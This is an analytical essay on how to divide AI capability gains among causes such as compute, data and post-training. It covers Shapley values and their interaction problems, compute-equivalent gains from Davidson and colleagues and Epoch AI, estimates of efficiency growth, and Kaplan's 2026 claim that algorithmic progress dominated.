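Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in explanations of predictions. Suppose a model has learned from data in which one feature is always the product of two others. Some methods of calculating Shapley values change one feature while keeping the others fixed, which tests the model on combinations that could never occur. The explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs absent from its training data.

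*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further with this objection, arguing that some sets of features should not count at all when dividing credit for a prediction, even though game theory lets any group of players form a coalition. Some combinations of old and new training methods are similarly doubtful. For example, a large transformer trained with SGD, an old optimizer that Gundlach and colleagues struggled to scale up, may have no meaningful score.

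A factorial grid avoids much of this problem. Patel and Han, for example, trained all 49 of their combinations of data and recipes. The objection is therefore much stronger against Shapley values for historical models than against those from an experiment.

Another possible reply is to leave out some of the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat for asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that put causes before their effects. Pretraining comes before post-training, so one could allow only the order that credits scale first. Post-training's share would then be 64% on the hard test, 38% on the original and 12% on the easy one, so the average would no longer be stable across the tests. The restriction is also debatable, because a developer could apply the new post-training to the old base model. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity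 to prior assumptions a significant limitation.

### What counts as a separate cause

The shares can also change when someone lists the same causes differently. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that always has the same value as another. Adding it to the list changes the credit for all the features, even though the predictions stay the same.

The same thing happens in the running example if someone lists scale twice, once as FLOP and once as money spent on compute. Either entry is enough to show that the model is large. Post-training then comes before both entries in a third of the orders, whereas it came before the single scale entry in half. Its Shapley share rises from 37% to 46% on the hard test and falls from 36% to 28% on the easy one.

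Nobody would make such an obvious mistake, but a real cause can often be split in more than one sensible way. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a single AIME problem is a good test, because their six success rates cover every combination of a stronger base model, RL and partial credit. (The kind of reward makes no difference without RL.)

All three changes together raise the success rate from 3.9% to 86.7%, a gain of 82.8 points. If RL with partial credit counts as one cause, it gets 90% of the gain and the stronger base model gets 10%. If RL and the partial-credit reward count as two causes, the same models and scores give them 56% and 17%, a total of 73%, and the base model's share rises to 27%.

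Splitting a cause changes its combined share only if three or more causes interact in a way that their pairwise interactions don't explain. Here they do, because the stronger base model helps a great deal when only the final answer earns a reward and slightly hurts when partial credit is available. Erdil and Besiroglu also split algorithmic progress into a part that makes compute more effective and a part that makes data more effective. The parts add up to the unsplit share, either because such interactions are small in their formula or because they calculated the total by adding the parts.

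### Showing the interaction

A cause's Shapley value includes half of each of its pairwise interactions but doesn't show how large they are. Interactions can even cancel a cause's credit entirely. Suppose an old, small model scores 20. It scores 10 with new post-training alone, 50 with new scale alone, and 60 with both. Post-training lowers the small model's score by 10 points and raises the large model's by 10, so its Shapley value is zero even though it matters for both models.

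*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar failures occur when Shapley values are used to explain predictions. Some relevant features get a value of zero, while some irrelevant ones get credit. The proofs rely on a specific logical definition of relevance, so they do not carry over directly to training methods, but the post-training example needs no such definition.

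One remedy is to report the range over orders next to the average. For the AIME experiment, the figures in points are these:

| Cause | Smallest contribution | Shapley value | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger base model | −5.5 | 22.1 | 75.7 |
| RL | 6.3 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| Partial credit | 0 | 13.9 | 82.0 |

The averages suggest a clear ranking, with RL first and partial credit last, but the ranges show that each of the three can contribute most of the gain or almost none of it. Calculating the ranges requires no extra experiments, since the Shapley value already uses all these contributions.

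Another remedy is to count interactions separately. With two causes, the gain divides into what each adds alone and what they add only together. On the hard test, scale alone accounts for 36% of the gain, post-training alone for 10% and the interaction for 54%, so most of the gain required both. The shares are still measured from the old model, and the interaction still depends on the unit of measurement.

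With more than two causes, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over those cases:

I_ij = Σ w(T) · [v(T and i and j) − v(T and i) − v(T and j) + v(T)]

T is any set of the other causes, t is the number of causes in T, and the weights are w(T) = t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. For three causes, the index is the average of the pair's interactions with and without the third cause.

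In the AIME experiment, the interaction between RL and the stronger base model is +53.0 points without partial credit and −28.2 points with it. The index is the average of these, +12.4, which suggests mild synergy and obscures the strong synergy without partial credit and the redundancy with it. With only three causes, it is therefore better to publish the whole table of scores. The index is more useful with more causes, since ten causes have 1,024 combinations but only 45 pairs, although calculating it exactly would still require a score for every combination.

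## Translating every cause into extra training compute

A Shapley value divides a gain in the same units as the scores. The other main way to calculate shares first converts each improvement into training compute. If a better architecture improves a model as much as five times the compute would, and a round of reinforcement learning (RL) as much as ten times, researchers can compare the two with each other and with an actual increase in compute. They usually calculate an architecture's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from its effect on loss. For post-training they need benchmark scores, because pretraining loss does not measure its effect.

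### Measuring a CEG on a benchmark

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied the CEG to post-training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take models without the improvement, at several levels of training compute, and fit a curve that relates compute to score.
2. Add the improvement to a model that used compute C, and measure its new score.
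3. Use the curve to find C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach that score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose models without the improvement score 30% with 10^23 FLOP, 50% with 10^24 and 70% with 10^25. A logistic curve fits these scores exactly:

score = σ(0.847 · (log₁₀ C − 24))

A model with the improvement scores 65% when trained with 10^24 FLOP. The log-odds of 65% are 0.619, so the curve reaches that score when log₁₀ C is 24 + 0.619/0.847, or 24.73. C′ is therefore 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the CEG is 5.4.

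The result depends heavily on how steep the curve is. In the table, the same improvement adds the same 15 points on three benchmarks, but extra compute helps much less on the second, and on the third the curve never rises above 60%:

| | Steep curve | Nearly flat curve | Curve with a ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, 10^24 FLOP | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Old method, 10^25 FLOP | 70% | 52.5% | 55% |
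| New method, 10^24 FLOP | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| CEG | 5.4 | 1.5 million | undefined |
| CEG if the new score is 62% or 68% | 3.8 or 7.8 | 78,000 or 34 million | undefined |

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise performance by the same amount. Its logarithm is the gain in log-odds of success divided by the slope of the curve of log-odds against log compute, so for the same gain, halving the slope squares the CEG. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may only mean that additional training compute does little for the task. They give no CEG for many agent programs, which let a model run chemistry experiments, for example, because a model without such a program cannot do these tasks at all.

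### Five kinds of post-training improvement

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They calculated CEGs from published results for five kinds of improvement, including some that change only how people use a model:

| Kind | Example | CEG | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaching a model to use a web browser | over 13 | unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10× |
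| Scaffolding | An agent program that searches through possible solutions | over 10 | about 80× |
| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 200× |
| Data | Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 | unchanged |

Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The compute-equivalent gain excludes the compute a model uses to answer, so the 26× gain from choosing among 100 answers is a poor guide to how much compute someone who runs the model all day would save.

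Many of these figures are lower bounds. When a small model with an improvement beats a larger one without it, the CEG must be at least the ratio of their training compute. The GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text, so their compute ratio is 26. Choosing among answers and putting solved examples in the prompt are therefore both listed as "over 26". They would be listed that way whether the true value was 30 or 3,000.

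For other improvements, Davidson and colleagues interpolated between two models' scores, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. One method of training a model to check solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated the CEG as 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The same improvement can be equivalent to very different amounts of training compute on different tasks. Toolformer, a model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 20 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, and over 7 on another set of questions. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

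Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers, is a more extreme case. Its developers also tried majority voting, in which the model solves a problem many times and submits the most common answer. The estimated CEGs were as follows:

| | MATH (competition problems) | OCWCourses (university science) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MMLU-STEM (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
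| Fine-tuning | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning and voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

Voting multiplies the CEG by about 700 on MATH but only 1.2 on GSM8K (the second row divided by the first). Davidson and colleagues find some of these numbers implausibly high and suspect that a straight line is the wrong curve to fit. On MATH, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat the original with 540 billion, so the CEG is at least 67 even without fitting a line.

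Their largest estimate for instruction tuning, over 3,900×, comes from multiplying two gains in InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Training it to imitate human answers was worth over 30×, and RL a further 130×. At that rate, a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters would match an untuned one with about 5 trillion, far larger than any GPT-3 model. The gains were also measured by which answers people preferred, which is what the RL trained for. InstructGPT showed no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

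### Reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI used the same approach to estimate the gain from reasoning training. It fitted a logistic curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. By this estimate, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute actually used. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the CEGs ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

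Some of the range comes from the choice of benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the largest thinking budget, 64,000 tokens, had a CEG four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, so the CEG for these is about 1. It helped little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, though there are exceptions.

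The thinking budget matters too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Each contributed roughly half of the gain on a log scale, so a total gain of 10× would be about 3.2× from each. But this split counts training first, so any gain that requires both is attributed to thinking. It also errs in the other direction, because even without extended thinking the new model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and any benefit from that extra length is counted as training.

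Epoch AI had to assume which base model each reasoning model came from. If o3 had a better base than GPT-4o, for example, some of its gain would come from pretraining. Losses since published by Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this concern. o3's pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, though they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The base models could still differ in ways that loss doesn't measure.

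A remaining bias would make the estimate too low. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve is steeper than it would be for compute alone. If each tenfold increase in compute came with better methods equivalent to another threefold increase, a measured CEG of 10 would correspond to a true CEG of 30.

Scores on Anthropic's index allow a rough check of Epoch AI's range. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Suppose that GPT-4.5's advantage came entirely from training compute. If it used five times as much as GPT-4o, a 15.5-point gain would correspond to 5^1.55, or about 12, times as much compute. If it used ten times as much, the gain would correspond to about 35 times as much. Both results are within Epoch AI's range, but they differ threefold because we don't know how much more compute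 GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4o.

### What the conversion gains and what it assumes

In the running example, converting to compute removes the effect of the test's difficulty. Suppose the increase in scale, which adds 2 to a model's ability, is a tenfold increase in compute. Post-training adds 1, as much as half of that increase on a log scale, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is √10, or about 3.2. The CEG is the same on the hard, original and easy tests because each test's curve turns ability into a score in the same way whether the ability came from compute or post-training. Post-training's share of the total gain, measured in log compute, is a third on all three tests, regardless of which improvement is credited first.

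The example gives a clean answer because the curves with and without post-training are parallel in it, the same distance apart at every level of compute. If post-training added 2 to the larger model's ability instead of 1, its CEG would be 3.2 at the old scale and 10 at the new one. Its log share would then be 25% if it were credited first and 50% if it were credited last. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, but they did not model this effect. They calculated each CEG at the scale that the technique's developers had tested.

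Log shares also require the separate gains to multiply, and they often don't. The reference method must be fixed too, because gains measured against an old method can look larger as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If so, their reference would always be recent, and growth in compute would inflate their estimates only a little.

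Even a well-measured CEG applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. More pretraining improves a model at almost everything, while giving it a calculator helps with arithmetic. Reasoning training with a CEG of 10 on mathematics may improve a model's mathematics as much as ten times the pretraining compute would, but the larger pretraining run would probably also have taught the model more facts. For very large CEGs, the equivalent pretraining run may not be possible. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

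The line between compute and algorithms also depends on how engineering work is counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the engineering needed to keep chips busy as they get faster and developers use more of them in parallel. If a company keeps using the same fraction of its chips' peak speed, it seems to have more compute but no better algorithms. Suppose peak speed rises tenfold, and without new engineering the fraction in use would fall from 40% to 10%. Actual compute would then grow only 2.5-fold. The engineering provides the remaining factor of 4, which is 60% of the tenfold increase on a log scale, but a CEG calculation attributes the whole increase to compute.

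### Estimates of yearly efficiency growth

Dividing several years of progress between compute and everything else requires a rate at which training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's 2026 review collects the published estimates, most of which mainly reflect pretraining:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
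| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | up to 50× |
| The same work, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| The same work, regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |

The review found only one estimate for post-training alone, an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic, given without any reasoning. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, guesses that total efficiency, including post-training, grows about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

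Log shares make this disagreement look much smaller. If frontier compute grows 4.1-fold a year, efficiency gets 33% of the credit when it improves 2× a year, 62% at 10× and 73% at 50×. A 25-fold difference in rates becomes little more than a twofold difference in shares, but that is still enough to leave open whether compute or efficiency contributed more.

Direct comparisons, which track the least compute any model has needed to reach a chosen capability, can give absurd results when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and an estimated fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

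The catch-up estimate in the last row uses this method to measure how quickly later models can match a capability that someone has already reached. It calculates a rate for each of several score levels, using training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median rate was 16× a year. A weighted average of the logarithms, with weights chosen partly by judgement, gave 57×, so the headline range was 16× to 60×. Without one score level that had a rate of 30,000× a year, the weighted average would be about 25×.

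A critic objected that the result came mainly from two reference models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next one makes progress look faster than it was. The author repeated the analysis without either model and got a median of 16× and an average of 44×. The critic then accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The objection weakens the upper figure but not the median. Without Grok 3, the level with the extreme rate still shows about 3,000× a year, probably because its data cover only seven months.

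One pair of models from the same developer gives a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. This comparison and the catch-up estimate leave out the compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

Catch-up can also be much faster than progress at the frontier. Distillation lets a small model match a larger one with little compute, but the larger model has to exist first. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lowers the compute needed for existing capabilities without making new ones possible at 10^25 FLOP. A rate of 16× a year is therefore more useful for predicting when smaller developers will match today's best models than for dividing those models' own gains among their causes.

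### Did algorithms dominate recent progress?

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish makes a slightly weaker claim in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not only from more compute. Their main evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

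That figure includes post-training compute, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A longer RL run therefore counts as more compute, while a better RL method counts as algorithmic progress. If better training data also counts as algorithmic progress, the claim is compatible with Patel and Han's finding that data contributed more than model recipes, but it doesn't separate the contributions of architecture, data and post-training methods.

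It also needs a reference model. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model with 10^26 FLOP would have used five times as much. The table gives the log share of algorithms over three years for that model and for a hypothetical one with 10^27 FLOP, at different rates of efficiency growth:

| Efficiency growth per year | Model with 10^26 FLOP | Model with 10^27 FLOP |
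|---|---|---|
| 2× | 56% | 35% |
| 3× | 67% | 46% |
| 10× | 81% | 64% |
| 50× | 88% | 75% |

For the model with 10^26 FLOP, algorithms dominate if efficiency grew by more than about 1.7× a year, and all the central estimates in Epoch AI's review are above that. For the larger model, efficiency would need to have grown by more than 3.7× a year. The larger case matters because Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, and according to a reply to backslashN, its largest ones may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 is also another company's model, and its compute is an outside estimate.

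Kaplan's claim is therefore well supported for models below 10^26 FLOP, if "algorithmic" includes data and post-training. McCandlish says that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, so the case may be even stronger than the published rates suggest. Anyone who assumes that a model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it used 10^26 will underestimate its efficiency threefold. But distillation from a larger model would make a Claude model look more efficient than it is.

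Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the metric. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show almost no progress by pretraining loss, but they gain 10 points on Anthropic's capability index. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's recent models has been falling much faster since early 2026, but Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated as much. An estimate based on loss could therefore show a sharp recent acceleration where one based on benchmarks shows a mild one.

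Anthropic is also developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, METR found, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's view is that AI itself caused most of this speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Either explanation could lead to better algorithms at a given level of compute, so Kaplan's claim can be true under both and is not evidence for one over the other.

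McCandlish still calls compute an essential basis for AI research, but he concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. How long the lower threshold would keep its advantage depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is disputed. Developers could offset the tenfold reduction in about two years if efficiency grows 3× a year, or in one year if it grows 10×.
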